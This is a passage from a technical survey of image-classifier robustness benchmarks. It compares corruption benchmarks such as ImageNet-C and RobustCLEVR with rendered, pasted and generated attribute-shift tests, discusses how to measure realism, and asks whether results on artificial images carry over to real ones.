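| Can the label become wrong? | Yes, if the corruption hides the object | Rarely, since the software updates the label, though an object can end up hidden |
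| How strength is scaled | By severity, usually in five steps | By the strength of a correlation or the scarcity of a value |
| Can a frozen model take the test? | Yes, on any photographs whose categories it knows | Only if it can already name the objects and attributes |
| Failures the test can't detect | Reliance on cues that survive the corruption, such as a typical background | Sensitivity to noise, blur or weather, and to anything missing from the description |

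Fog, like a new camera, changes how the same objects look, and it too is an attribute shift if weather is counted as an attribute. A change in brightness can also be either a corruption or an attribute shift. ImageNet-C includes it as a corruption, but a tester can also dim a lamp in a scene before rendering it. Dimming the lamp changes the shadows and highlights, while darkening a finished photograph leaves them where they were.

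Whether a corruption makes a label wrong depends on the task. A school bus in light fog is still recognisable as a school bus, but darkening a CLEVR image enough can make a yellow block look brown, which is also a block colour in that dataset. A model that answers "brown" is then marked wrong even though it described the image correctly. At the highest severities, some objects may be unrecognisable to anyone, so a perfect score on a corruption benchmark may be impossible. Estimating the highest achievable score would require testing people on the same images.

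Corruption benchmarks have their clearest advantage in testing frozen models. Testers can run an ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-C without further training, but before it can classify a cylinder in CLEVR, they have to train at least a new output layer on images whose attribute frequencies they choose.

A classifier can pass a corruption benchmark and fail an attribute-shift benchmark. An example is the earlier classifier that told mostly red cubes from mostly blue spheres by colour alone. A large red patch stays red under noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, so the classifier would still be right about 95% of the time on degraded copies of the held-out images, and its relative corruption error would be close to zero. Heavy fog would do more harm because it washes out colours. Yet when colours are balanced, the classifier does no better than guessing, even on clean images. The CLEVR-Hans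 network that relied on gray cubes might well have survived blur too, although Stammer and colleagues did not test this.

Suppose that colour and shape are independent in training, and that another classifier recognises cubes by the thin straight lines where their faces meet. Recolouring or enlarging a cube leaves those lines in place, so the classifier does well on every colour and size. But blur erases the lines and noise adds false ones across the image, so the classifier may fail at a severity that a person would barely notice.

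A classifier's reliance on backgrounds is especially easy to miss when a benchmark uses photographs. ImageNet-C keeps all the links between objects and backgrounds that ImageNet contains. If a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass around them, the grass is still there under the snow and the blur, so its mCE does not reveal this reliance.

### RobustCLEVR

In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) connect the two approaches by adding corruptions to CLEVR-like scenes in Blender. They object to three assumptions behind benchmarks such as ImageNet-C: that corruptions occur independently, that all severities are equally common, and that corrupted images never appear in training. In practice, one corruption often causes another. For instance, a camera in the dark needs a longer exposure, which causes motion blur, or a more sensitive sensor, which adds noise.

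Their generator picks the objects as CLEVR does, then draws the severity of each corruption from a causal model. If $\gamma_i$ is the severity of corruption $i$, then

$$\gamma_i = f_i(\gamma_{pa(i)}, \epsilon_i)$$

where $pa(i)$ stands for the corruptions that directly influence $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is a random number. If nothing influences $i$, its severity is random and independent, as in a conventional benchmark. Because the severities vary continuously, a tester can also plot how a score falls as a corruption gets stronger.

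Drenkow and Unberath tested six object-centric models, which divide an image into its objects rather than classify it. They trained the models on clean CLEVR images, then scored how well they divided test images. The score, mean intersection over union, is the number of pixels inside both the predicted and true outlines divided by the number inside either, so 100% means a perfect match. Each experiment used 10,000 scenes.

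In the tests with independent corruptions, severities came from either a uniform distribution, where every value in a range is equally likely, or a half-normal distribution, where small values are the most common and large ones are rare. The table gives the results for two of the models. Its last column compares the average corruption strength under the two distributions, calculated from the published settings on the assumption that the half-normal's scale parameter has its usual meaning.

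| Corruption | SPAIR, uniform | SPAIR, half-normal | GNM, uniform | GNM, half-normal | Average strength under half-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 61.0% | 61.3% | – |
| Blur | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 52.8% | Higher |
| Clouds | 57.9% | 49.0% | 35.4% | 30.0% | Higher |
| Defocus | 69.9% | 71.9% | 54.5% | 58.4% | Lower |
| Gamma (a change to the brightness curve) | 25.2% | 30.9% | 45.5% | 51.8% | Lower |
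| Lens distortion | 39.6% | 23.6% | 43.1% | 27.1% | About five times as high |
| Motion blur | 47.0% | 31.2% | 40.1% | 24.9% | About three times as high |
| Noise | 72.1% | 71.1% | 58.0% | 56.7% | Higher |

SPAIR scores lowest on gamma (25%) when severities follow a uniform distribution, but on lens distortion (24%) when they follow a half-normal one. Its score on lens distortion under the uniform distribution is 40%. A developer with time to fix only one weakness would therefore pick a different one depending on which distribution the tester assumed.

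The lower scores for lens distortion and motion blur, which Drenkow and Unberath attribute to the long tail of the half-normal distribution, may simply reflect a higher average severity. For lens distortion, the uniform distribution stops at 0.1, and about three-quarters of the half-normal draws lie above that. In all seven rows of the table, scores moved in the opposite direction to average severity. The experiment therefore reveals little about the effect of the distribution's shape, but it clearly shows how much a score depends on the severities sampled. The comparison between models was more stable, in that the best of the six models for each corruption in the table was the same under both distributions.

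The scoring probably exaggerates some of the losses, because Drenkow and Unberath compare the models' outlines with those of the uncorrupted scene. Lens distortion bends the picture, so a model that traced the visible objects perfectly would still lose points. When severities followed a half-normal distribution, every model had its lowest score on either lens distortion or motion blur, the two corruptions most likely to displace an object's outline.

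Drenkow and Unberath then linked the corruptions in a chain that runs from clouds through blur, gamma, lens distortion, motion blur and defocus to noise. Each corruption is added to the earlier ones and helps set the severity of the next. A strong gamma change, for example, allows only mild lens distortion. With uniform severities, SPAIR began 12 points ahead of GNM on clean scenes and finished 8 points behind, at 37.0% against 44.7%. Most of SPAIR's loss came at the gamma step, where GNM lost nothing. With half-normal severities, both models finished at 47.1%. Here the assumptions about severity do change which model looks better. Testing with noise alone would not have shown this, since it left SPAIR 14 points ahead. Drenkow and Unberath chose the links to produce varied images and don't claim that the chain matches any real camera. They also apply the corruptions late in the rendering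 process, which limits the realism.

In their last experiment, Drenkow and Unberath tested whether including a few corrupted images in training helps. They trained each model once on 50,000 clean scenes and once on a set in which each corruption affected 1% of the images. The results were mixed, although they report that the corrupted images generally made the models less robust, except for SPACE. SPAIR improved from 29% to 62% under gamma and from 48% to 58% under clouds, with almost no loss on clean scenes. IODINE fell from 65% to 29% on clean scenes, so it became worse at the whole task, not just at handling corruptions. SPACE scored 12% on everything after clean training, although it had reached 51% on clean scenes in the earlier experiments. These models vary a lot from one training run to the next, which is why Drenkow and Unberath had previously used the best of three runs. With only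 one run each here, some of the differences may be due to failed training runs.

Severity can also change the ranking of ordinary classifiers. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make photograph-like pictures of ImageNet categories with 14 changes of weather or style, each at five strengths. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the change and its strength, so a single average can hide the point at which a particular classifier starts to fail.

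Dünkel and colleagues' method can also produce wrong labels, because the image may no longer show the intended object as the generator adds more snow. Such images have to be removed, but an automatic filter of the kind used in earlier work also discarded 36% of the valid images. Many of these were hard to classify, so the classifiers' accuracy seemed to fall less than it really did. Dünkel and colleagues reduced the share to 12% with a better filter.

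### Training that resembles the test

A common objection to corruption benchmarks is that the corruptions are arbitrary filters, and that a developer can raise the score by training on similar ones without making the classifier robust in general. Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training doesn't fully prevent this. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaying several shifted copies of a training image produces an effect much like motion blur.

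To measure the resemblance, they ran altered images through a trained network and recorded how far each alteration moved the network's representation. If $f(t)$ is the average movement caused by alteration $t$, the distance between a training method with sampled alterations $\mathbb{A}$ and a corruption $c$ is

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

The formula uses the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a network can learn to handle a corruption from a few similar examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with 512 different combinations of alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between the network's error and the distance from the corruption to the nearest alteration was above 0.6, so networks usually did better on a corruption when their training had included something that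 looked like it.

A second benchmark uses ten corruptions chosen to be as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible, including checkerboards, sparkles and ripples. Their severities were set so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors on it as on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen colour and geometry changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
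| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian lowered the error by almost 9 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 1 point on the dissimilar corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it by 17 points on ImageNet-C and by a little over half as much on the dissimilar corruptions, though this network was ready-made and trained with different settings, so it is less exactly comparable to the standard network. Five other networks, whose robustness did not come mainly from altered training images, showed no consistent decline from ImageNet-C to the dissimilar corruptions, so these corruptions were probably not harder in general.

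The objection is therefore right about the size of the gains. A better ImageNet-C score can come mostly from training that closely resembled the test, as with Patch Gaussian. The choice of corruptions also matters a good deal. Without two of the ten new ones, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as standard training. But the gains did not disappear, and the methods that used the broadest range of alterations tended to keep more of them. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data and keeping a separate, dissimilar set for the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, but these look too much like the original 15 to serve that purpose.

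Developers can use the same tactic on attribute tests. If they know that a rendered test varies colour, they can randomly recolour the training images or turn them gray, and a classifier that names shapes will then probably pass. But its robustness to colour would be real, and the tester knows which attribute the score measures, whereas "corruptions in general" has no clear boundary.

Some researchers think ImageNet-C is too harsh. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey, quotes the argument that the benchmark gives a model no prior knowledge of a corruption, even if the model has already processed many images with the same one. A camera on a foggy road, for example, sends thousands of foggy images in a row, and a system could adjust to them. Researchers also disagree about whether scores on simulated corruptions predict performance on real ones. *The Many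 Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that they do for blurry photographs, while Taori and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion in the same year.

The main argument for corruption benchmarks is that they are practical. The programs run on any collection of labelled photographs, cost little, and let two laboratories repeat the same test years apart. A rendered-scene equivalent for ImageNet would need 3D models for all 1,000 categories, as Dünkel and colleagues note, and some conditions, such as snow, are hard to render convincingly. For a developer who wants to know whether a finished classifier will fail on noisy or out-of-focus pictures, it makes sense to start by degrading existing photographs. To find out whether the classifier relies on colour or background, the developer has to change those as well.

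## What realism means and how much control it costs

Vision systems in practical use rarely have to recognise coloured blocks, so researchers have tried to make test images more like the ones these systems process, while still changing one attribute at a time. What they had to give up depends on the kind of realism they wanted.

### Visual, statistical and task realism

Visual realism is how closely a test image resembles a photograph from the setting where the classifier will be used. Statistical realism is how closely the frequencies and combinations of attributes in a test set match those in that setting. A test set can have one without the other. A program might render bowls of fruit that people would take for photographs, but give each fruit one of eight colours at random, so that about seven in eight bananas aren't yellow. Or a tester might count how often boxes of each colour and size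 pass through a warehouse, then render plain blocks in the same proportions. Those images would match the warehouse in colour and size but wouldn't look like photographs of it.

A tester can often make up for missing statistical realism after the test by weighting the accuracy on each group by how common that group is in real use. If a classifier recognises 95% of yellow bananas and 60% of those in each other colour, its accuracy is 64% on the randomly coloured set. Its accuracy should be about 94% in a shop where 97% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green. This calculation works only if a rendered green banana is about as hard to recognise as a real one, so it can't make up for poor visual realism.

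Task realism concerns what the model has to do. Choosing one of 1,000 names for a single object in the middle of a picture is a different task from finding every pedestrian in a video, even if the same camera took the images. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023), a paper about evaluating language models, describes a similar distinction from the social sciences. Schmuckler (2001) proposed judging a laboratory study by how close its setting is to the real one, whether it measures the response that matters, and whether its materials resemble what people would encounter outside the laboratory. Visual and statistical realism both concern the materials, so a benchmark could have both and still test the wrong task.

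### Controlled photographs

A benchmark can control attributes with photographs instead of renders, but this takes a lot of work. NORB contains 1,944 photographs of each of its 50 toys, or 97,200 in all, covering combinations of viewing direction, camera height and lighting. Adding a second colour would have meant repainting every toy and photographing all the combinations again.

ObjectNet (2019) is a collection of photographs of objects in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Its makers varied the viewpoint, the object's rotation and the background. But *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) points out that ObjectNet has only a few settings for each of these, and that a tester can't change one while holding the others fixed. A tester can compare average accuracy on chairs seen from the front and from behind, but can't find out whether a classifier that missed a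 particular chair would have recognised it from the other side.

### Textures and pasted objects

*CLEVRTEX* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) presents a textured version of CLEVR. Each object, and the background, has one of 60 materials made from photographs, such as brickwork, fabric or forest floor. The generator places three to ten objects much as CLEVR's does, and adds a monkey's head to the usual three shapes. The tester still sets each object's shape, size, position, rotation and material, but colour is no longer a separate attribute because each material has its own colours. Some materials also push parts of the surface in or out, or make holes in it, so changing a cube's material can change its outline. If a classifier failed on a brick cube, the cause could be the brick texture or the altered shape.

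The added detail makes the images look richer but not statistically realistic, since the generator can cover a monkey's head with a forest-floor texture. Even so, when Karazija and colleagues tested object-centric models, not classifiers, all the leading methods of the time failed to learn good representations of the textured scenes, although they did very well on simpler ones.

To help find out why, Karazija and colleagues made versions with texture only on the objects or only on the background. In another version, the objects and background share one material, so only light, shadow and perspective reveal where the objects are. A tester can add realism to one part of the scene at a time to see which part causes the problem.

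Cutting objects out of photographs provides real textures without any 3D modelling. For *SI-SCORE*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) pasted 614 cut-out objects from 62 categories onto 867 photographed backgrounds, producing 611,608 images. They varied an object's size in steps of 1% of the image area, its position over a grid of 441 points, and its rotation in steps of 20 degrees. The rotation is only within the plane of the picture, because a cut-out shows only one side of the object. The object also keeps the lighting of its original photograph and casts no shadow on its new background.

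Changing an object's position can also crop it. When an object is centred in a corner, as little as a quarter of it may be visible, so lower accuracy near the edges could be due to the missing parts.

Yung and colleagues were aware that pasting might itself affect the classifiers. They averaged over more than 1,000 pairs of object and background, and compared models with each other instead of relying on absolute accuracy. In one comparison, CLIP's accuracy varied less with the object's position than a ResNet-50's did, although the ResNet-50 was over ten points more accurate on ImageNet. Another compared two versions of ResNet-50 that normalise the signals inside the network differently. One was better at small objects, the other at objects covering at least 40% of the image. These comparisons are convincing to the extent that pasting affects the models equally, which the experiment doesn't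 test.

### Rendered ImageNet objects

PUG, published in 2023, uses the video game software Unreal Engine to render 724 objects from 151 ImageNet categories. According to Galella and colleagues, its makers independently varied the camera, background and lighting, as well as the object's size, texture and orientation. PUG's makers released the images but not an open program for making more, so testers can't add new lighting or camera angles.

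MAPS lets testers render new images. Galella and colleagues collected 2,618 detailed 3D models from 560 ImageNet categories, and their software controls nine attributes: the background's hue and saturation; the camera's direction, elevation, distance and roll; and the light's direction, elevation and power. The object keeps the colour, material and shape its modeller gave it. MAPS covers many more categories than PUG, but testers can't yet use it to check whether a classifier relies on an object's colour. They also can't yet add neighbouring objects or hide part of the main one.

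Before testing classifiers on these objects, Galella and colleagues had to rule out bad 3D models as the cause of errors. For each object, a search program adjusted the nine settings to find a view that at least one of three classifiers named correctly. It succeeded for all but five objects, mostly long ones such as trains, and a Vision Transformer recognised those five once the camera could move closer. So every object has at least one view that a classifier can recognise, but the check doesn't establish that a person could recognise the object in every other view.

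The main experiment used 20 classifiers trained on ImageNet and 5,000 images of each object from 100 of the categories. Ten values for each of nine attributes would already give a billion combinations, so Galella and colleagues sampled them. Their method divides the range of each attribute into as many slices as there are images and uses every slice once. For each image with settings $\theta$, they calculated the margin of the correct category $c$,

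$$y_c(\theta) = z_c(\theta) - \max_{i \neq c} z_i(\theta)$$

where $z_i$ is the score that the classifier gives to category $i$. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. They then fitted an equation that estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers it.

On average across the models, greater camera distance lowered the margin more than any other attribute. Distance and elevation were among the three most important attributes for every classifier, regardless of its accuracy on ImageNet. Very low or very high camera angles did the most damage. Roll and background saturation also had considerable effects, while lighting mattered less. Galella and colleagues explain the pattern by ImageNet's photographs, in which distant objects and extreme angles are presumably scarce, but they did not measure how scarce.

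The importance of distance also depends on the range they chose. They standardised the effects, so each one is

$$\beta_j = b_j \, \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_y}$$

where $b_j$ is the change in the margin per unit of attribute $j$, $\sigma_j$ is the spread of that attribute in the test images, and $\sigma_y$ is the spread of the margin. Distance ran from 1 to 8, and an object eight times as far away covers only about 1/64 as many pixels. With a range of 1 to 2, distance would probably have mattered much less. The ranking therefore describes these classifiers under these particular ranges. It can't show which attribute would cause most errors in use, and Galella and colleagues themselves say that MAPS isn't meant to measure absolute robustness in deployment.

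This problem affects comparisons between classifiers less, because all the classifiers were tested on the same images. These comparisons produced two results that overall accuracy would not have shown. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate on both ImageNet and the rendered images, but background saturation and light power affected them quite differently. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, had sensitivities more like those of transformers than those of older convolutional networks.

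### Images from generative models

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling the ones it trained on. It can produce whole scenes without 3D models, but no scene description determines what appears in them, so the tester needs another way to control the images.

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, controlled the random numbers from which the model makes an image, known as its latent code. In one experiment, the codes for the training images came from one half of a high-dimensional sphere, and the codes for the test images came from a half turned by some angle. They define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

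$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{train}}) \cap \text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}{|\text{supp}(p_{\text{shift}})|}$$

Here $\text{supp}(p)$ is the region that the codes come from. For two hemispheres rotated by an angle $\theta$ from each other, the intensity is $\theta/180°$, so a turn of 45° gives 0.25. The formula ignores how the codes are spread within each region, which matters in a space with thousands of dimensions. With the paper's sampling procedure, the training and test codes would hardly overlap even after a turn of 10°, so a low intensity makes the shift look milder than it is. Larger angles still mean larger shifts, so the intensity can still be used to compare severities.

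Friedman and Chowers made small images resembling those in two standard photograph collections. The shifted images looked much like the training images, but every classifier they trained lost accuracy on them. Doubling the number of training images from the same half of the sphere barely changed one network's robustness, while training it on images from the whole sphere made it completely robust. In the CLEVR-HOPE experiments, more images of the same kind also did not close the gap.

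However, the tester sets only the severity of the shift, not which attribute changes. A turn of 30° may alter pose, colour and background together, so a developer can't tell from the result what to fix. Friedman and Chowers also report no check that the shifted images still showed the intended category, so some of the lost accuracy could come from wrong labels.

CNS-Bench, by Dünkel and colleagues, does use named changes of weather and style. For each category and change, a small addition to the image generator learns the difference between, say, "school bus" and "school bus in heavy snow". If $\theta$ now stands for the generator's original parameters and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the learned addition, the altered generator is

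$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

and the tester makes the snow heavier by raising $s$. The addition is inactive during the first quarter of the generation steps, when the layout forms, so the bus mostly stays where it was.

A wrong label is one kind of error that is rare with a graphics program but can occur with this method, for example when the snow has replaced the bus. To find mislabelled images, Dünkel and colleagues compare each image with two captions, one naming only the category and the other also naming the change. They also compare it with the unaltered image, using features from two networks, CLIP and DINOv2. If at least two of these four comparisons give a low similarity, they discard the image. None of the networks used in these comparisons was trained on ImageNet, which reduces the risk of keeping only images that are easy for ImageNet classifiers.

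On a human-labelled set, the filter caught 88% of the images that no longer showed the right category. In a separate user study, about 1% of the images in the finished benchmark were wrong.

The other error is an unintended change, which can also happen with generated faces. For example, the addition for snow might also put mountains behind the bus. A filter for wrong labels won't remove the image, but a classifier that fails on it may have been misled by the mountains. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute failures to the intended change. They trained a separate addition for each category partly to capture what accompanies it in the real world. Real snow comes with grey skies and hidden roads, so including them improves statistical realism but makes the effect of the snow harder to isolate.

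The table gives some of the results as relative corruption errors, calculated as in ImageNet-C, so lower is better. The classifiers on the left were all trained on ImageNet with labels, and those on the right are the same transformer, ViT, trained in different ways.

| Architecture | Relative error | Training of ViT | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 57% | DINO, without labels | 64% |
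| DeiT3 | 61% | MoCo v3, without labels | 67% |
| ConvNeXt | 69% | With labels, on a larger ImageNet first | 72% |
| ResNet-152 | 79% | MAE, without labels | 73% |
| ViT | 93% | With labels, ImageNet only | 93% |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models such as VMamba are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. But the gap between VMamba and DeiT3, a transformer, is 4 points, while the gap between DeiT3 and ViT, a transformer with an older training recipe, is 32. The training recipe therefore seems to matter more than the type of network. They also conclude that pretraining without labels helps more than extra labelled data, which is true of DINO and MoCo v3 but not of MAE.

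Some of these errors may be defensible. Classifiers tended to fail suddenly as the cartoon style grew stronger. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that they may have switched to "comic book", which is also an ImageNet category. The label "school bus" is still right for a cartoon of a school bus, but "comic book" isn't obviously wrong.

### Measuring realism

Researchers often judge the realism of their images by eye. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, tried to measure realism. They took 40 clear-day pictures from a car-mounted camera and used six methods to turn each into a scene with fog, rain, snow or darkness. Two are software libraries that apply fixed rules, such as darkening the image or adding noise. The other four are generative models that follow written instructions.

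Three vision-language models acted as a jury. They saw each edited picture beside the original, and accepted it only if the weather or darkness looked convincing and the rest of the scene was intact. As a second measure, Ruck and colleagues used CLIP to turn each picture into a vector $\mathbf{x}$ and calculated its distance from real photographs of condition $k$:

$$d_k(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x} - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (\mathbf{x} - \mu_k)}, \qquad d_{\text{rel}} = d_k(\mathbf{x}) - d_0(\mathbf{x})$$

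Here $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for real photographs of that condition. The term $d_0$ is the same distance calculated for all the bad-weather and night photographs together. Subtracting it removes much of what street scenes have in common.

| Editing method | Accepted by the jury | Average distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8% | 53.7 |
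| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug (fixed rules) | 26.3% | 201.5 |

The generative models do much better on both measures, but a different model comes first on each. The measures also differ on how close the edits come to real photographs. The real photographs had average distances of about 3 or less, far below any of the edited sets, but the jury accepted 92% of the real snow pictures and 92.5% of Qwen's. These acceptance rates don't show that Qwen's snow is more realistic than real snow, because the jury had different instructions for the real photographs and saw them without a second picture for comparison. It may also have rejected some because the snow was light.

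The judges' standards also differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two accepted over 70% of the edited ones. Ruck and colleagues did not have people rate the images, so it's unclear whether Gemini was too strict or the others missed visible faults. They recommend using the scores only to rank methods.

Neither measure tests whether the set as a whole has the right mix of conditions. If an editing model produced a downpour every time it was asked for rain, each picture might pass, even though much real rain is light.

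When the jury rejected imgaug's pictures, it was almost always because they looked artificial, whereas it usually rejected those from GPT-Image-1 and Qwen because the model had altered the content of the scene. Ruck and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between looking real and preserving the scene. But the jury rejected few of Qwen's pictures, so by its standards Qwen usually managed both. Altered content alone accounted for only about 3.5% of all judgements on Qwen's pictures, compared with about 10.5% for GPT-Image-1. Small changes that the judges overlooked could still affect a classifier, and Ruck and colleagues did not examine how precisely a user can control what the models produce.

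### From spheres to scanned objects

Adding realism is useful only if it can change the conclusion of a test. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) examined whether it does by rendering the same camera views with increasingly complex objects. The study concerns what frozen networks represent, not how well they classify images.

Each scene contains two objects, and the camera moves around them. The software adjusts the camera's aim and zoom to keep the objects' centres on the same two pixels, so their positions in the image carry no information about where the camera is. Ding passed the images through eight pretrained networks and trained a linear decoder on each network's features to estimate the viewing direction. Some test views were close to those used to train the decoders, and others were well away from them.

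With plain spheres, the decoders for seven of the eight networks were off by 6° to 8° on the distant views, where random guessing would be off by 90°. A decoder that received only measurements of the objects and their shadows did as well as the network decoders on nearby views, but was off by 63° on distant ones. The networks therefore seemed to hold information about direction beyond those measurements.

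The table gives the average errors for two of the networks as the scenes change. PixArt-α is an image generator, and DINOv2 is the image network used in EditCLEVR.

| Scenes | PixArt-α, near | PixArt-α, distant | DINOv2, near | DINOv2, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spheres | 4.5° | 6.5° | 2.6° | 6.8° |
| Spheres, varied lighting | 6.1° | 8.1° | 2.4° | 6.9° |
| Spheres, varied colours | 9.8° | 11.8° | 2.8° | 6.0° |
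| Spheres, varied floors | 9.7° | 39.8° | 5.6° | 16.7° |
| Cylinders | 3.0° | 67.8° | 1.2° | 54.6° |
| Simple shapes, everything varied | 17.1° | 58.5° | 6.5° | 34.3° |
| Scanned household objects | 22.7° | 94.4° | 10.4° | 47.5° |

Replacing the spheres with cylinders, which are no more realistic, caused most of the increase in error on distant views. A tester who had gone straight from spheres to scanned objects would probably have blamed realism. Ding suggests that the decoders learnt to use the visible top of the cylinder, whose appearance also depends on the camera's height, and all the distant views had unfamiliar heights. The original result depended on a special property of spheres, and more variety among simple shapes was enough to reveal this.

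Realism may have added to the errors at the last step, but the shapes, texture, lighting, floor and rendering method all changed together, so Ding's results can't separate their effects. With scanned objects, the error on distant views also varied by network, from 14° for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 22° for MAE to 108° for Stable Diffusion 3. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight test scenes.

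In every scene with spheres, the same two directions in a network's feature space tracked the cosine and sine of the viewing angle. This did not hold for scanned objects in any of the networks, since each pair of objects had its own two directions.

The scanned objects also took more work to prepare. Ding downloaded 500, but only 233 had suitable proportions. Strongly coloured lighting turned six scenes almost entirely magenta, so they had to be rendered again. One object had to be replaced because it was hollow in the middle.

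### Whether control and realism have to trade off

The idea of a trade-off between realism and control is older than these benchmarks. Liao and Xiao describe a version that McGrath set out for the social sciences in 1995. McGrath used "realism" to mean how the situation in which researchers gather evidence relates to the situations they want it to apply to. A field study in a workplace has the most realism because people are in their normal surroundings. A controlled experiment usually has less because the researchers intrude on the situation. In Liao and Xiao's account, McGrath held that realism can, but doesn't always, conflict with precise measurement and with results that generalise to other settings.

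McGrath's reason for thinking that control reduces realism applies less well to image classifiers. People may behave differently because they know they are in an experiment, but a classifier receives only pixels, so it would give the same output for a controlled image and a photograph with identical pixels. Control therefore reduces realism only where it changes the pixels or how often particular images occur.

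Vision scientists have had a similar argument about which images to use in studying sight. In 2005, Rust and Movshon defended artificial images in *In Praise of Artifice*, while Felsen and Dan argued for natural ones.

Most real bananas are yellow and most real cucumbers are green, so a set of images that reproduces this link can't also make colour independent of the type of fruit, however good the rendering is. A tester can still isolate colour by sampling scenes with realistic frequencies and then changing one colour in each to make a matched pair. The edited scenes will include blue bananas, which can look real but are not at all typical of a shop. These scenes show whether the classifier relies on colour, but their error rate shouldn't go directly into an estimate of accuracy in use.

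Realistic conditions also tend to change several things at once. Heavy snow whitens the road, hides kerbs and dims the light. A tester who adds only falling flakes changes a single attribute, but the result doesn't look like a snowy street. With a graphics program, the tester can set the flakes, the road and the light separately to find out which one causes errors. Changing them all together gives a better measure of how well a classifier works in snow, but doesn't show why it fails. Both tests can use equally detailed images, so the choice depends on what the tester wants to learn and doesn't require trading visual realism for control.

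Most of the other losses of control come from the amount of work involved. A tester could recolour the objects in MAPS, but would have to work out which parts of each of the 2,618 models to recolour. Unintended changes in generated images may become rarer as generators improve, but checking for them will still take work, because people and programs can only look for changes that somebody has thought of.

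The supply of 3D models also limits which categories a tester can include. MAPS covers at least 80% of ImageNet's musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, and MAPS has models for five of them.

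## Whether results on artificial images carry over to real ones

A result on artificial images can carry over to photographs in one respect and not in another. A classifier might score 90% on rendered scenes and 60% on photographs, yet beat the same rivals on both. Four things could carry over:

- The absolute score: the model is right about as often on photographs as on artificial images.
- The ranking of models: the model that does best on the artificial images also does best on photographs.
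- The ranking of factors by harm: if distance costs a model more accuracy than lighting does in artificial images, it also does so in photographs.
- The existence of a failure: if changing some attribute makes a model fail on artificial images, the same change makes it fail on photographs.

A developer choosing between two models needs only their ranking to carry over to real images, whereas one estimating an error rate needs the absolute score to carry over. Researchers use "synthetic" for altered photographs, rendered scenes and pictures from generative models, and evidence about one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others.

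### Robustness to altered photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. Others were natural shifts, meaning test sets of unaltered images that differ from ImageNet's own. ImageNetV2, for example, repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs.

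More accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted images too, so Taori and colleagues measured how much robustness a classifier has beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Write $\text{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test set and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy to expect from a classifier with standard accuracy $x$. To estimate $\beta$, they rescaled the accuracies and fitted a line to the results of 78 classifiers trained without any special measures for robustness. The effective robustness of $f$ is then

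$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose that ordinary classifiers with 80% standard accuracy score 70% on the shifted images, and those with 90% score 80%. A classifier that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, even though it is more accurate on both test sets.

A training method can raise effective robustness and still be a bad choice if it lowers accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test. This happened with classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors. On a test for mistakes among neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

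Robustness to corruptions did not predict robustness to natural shifts well. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Results were similar for the other natural shifts. The correlations may be low partly because hardly any classifier had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. In the best case, training on a far larger collection reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

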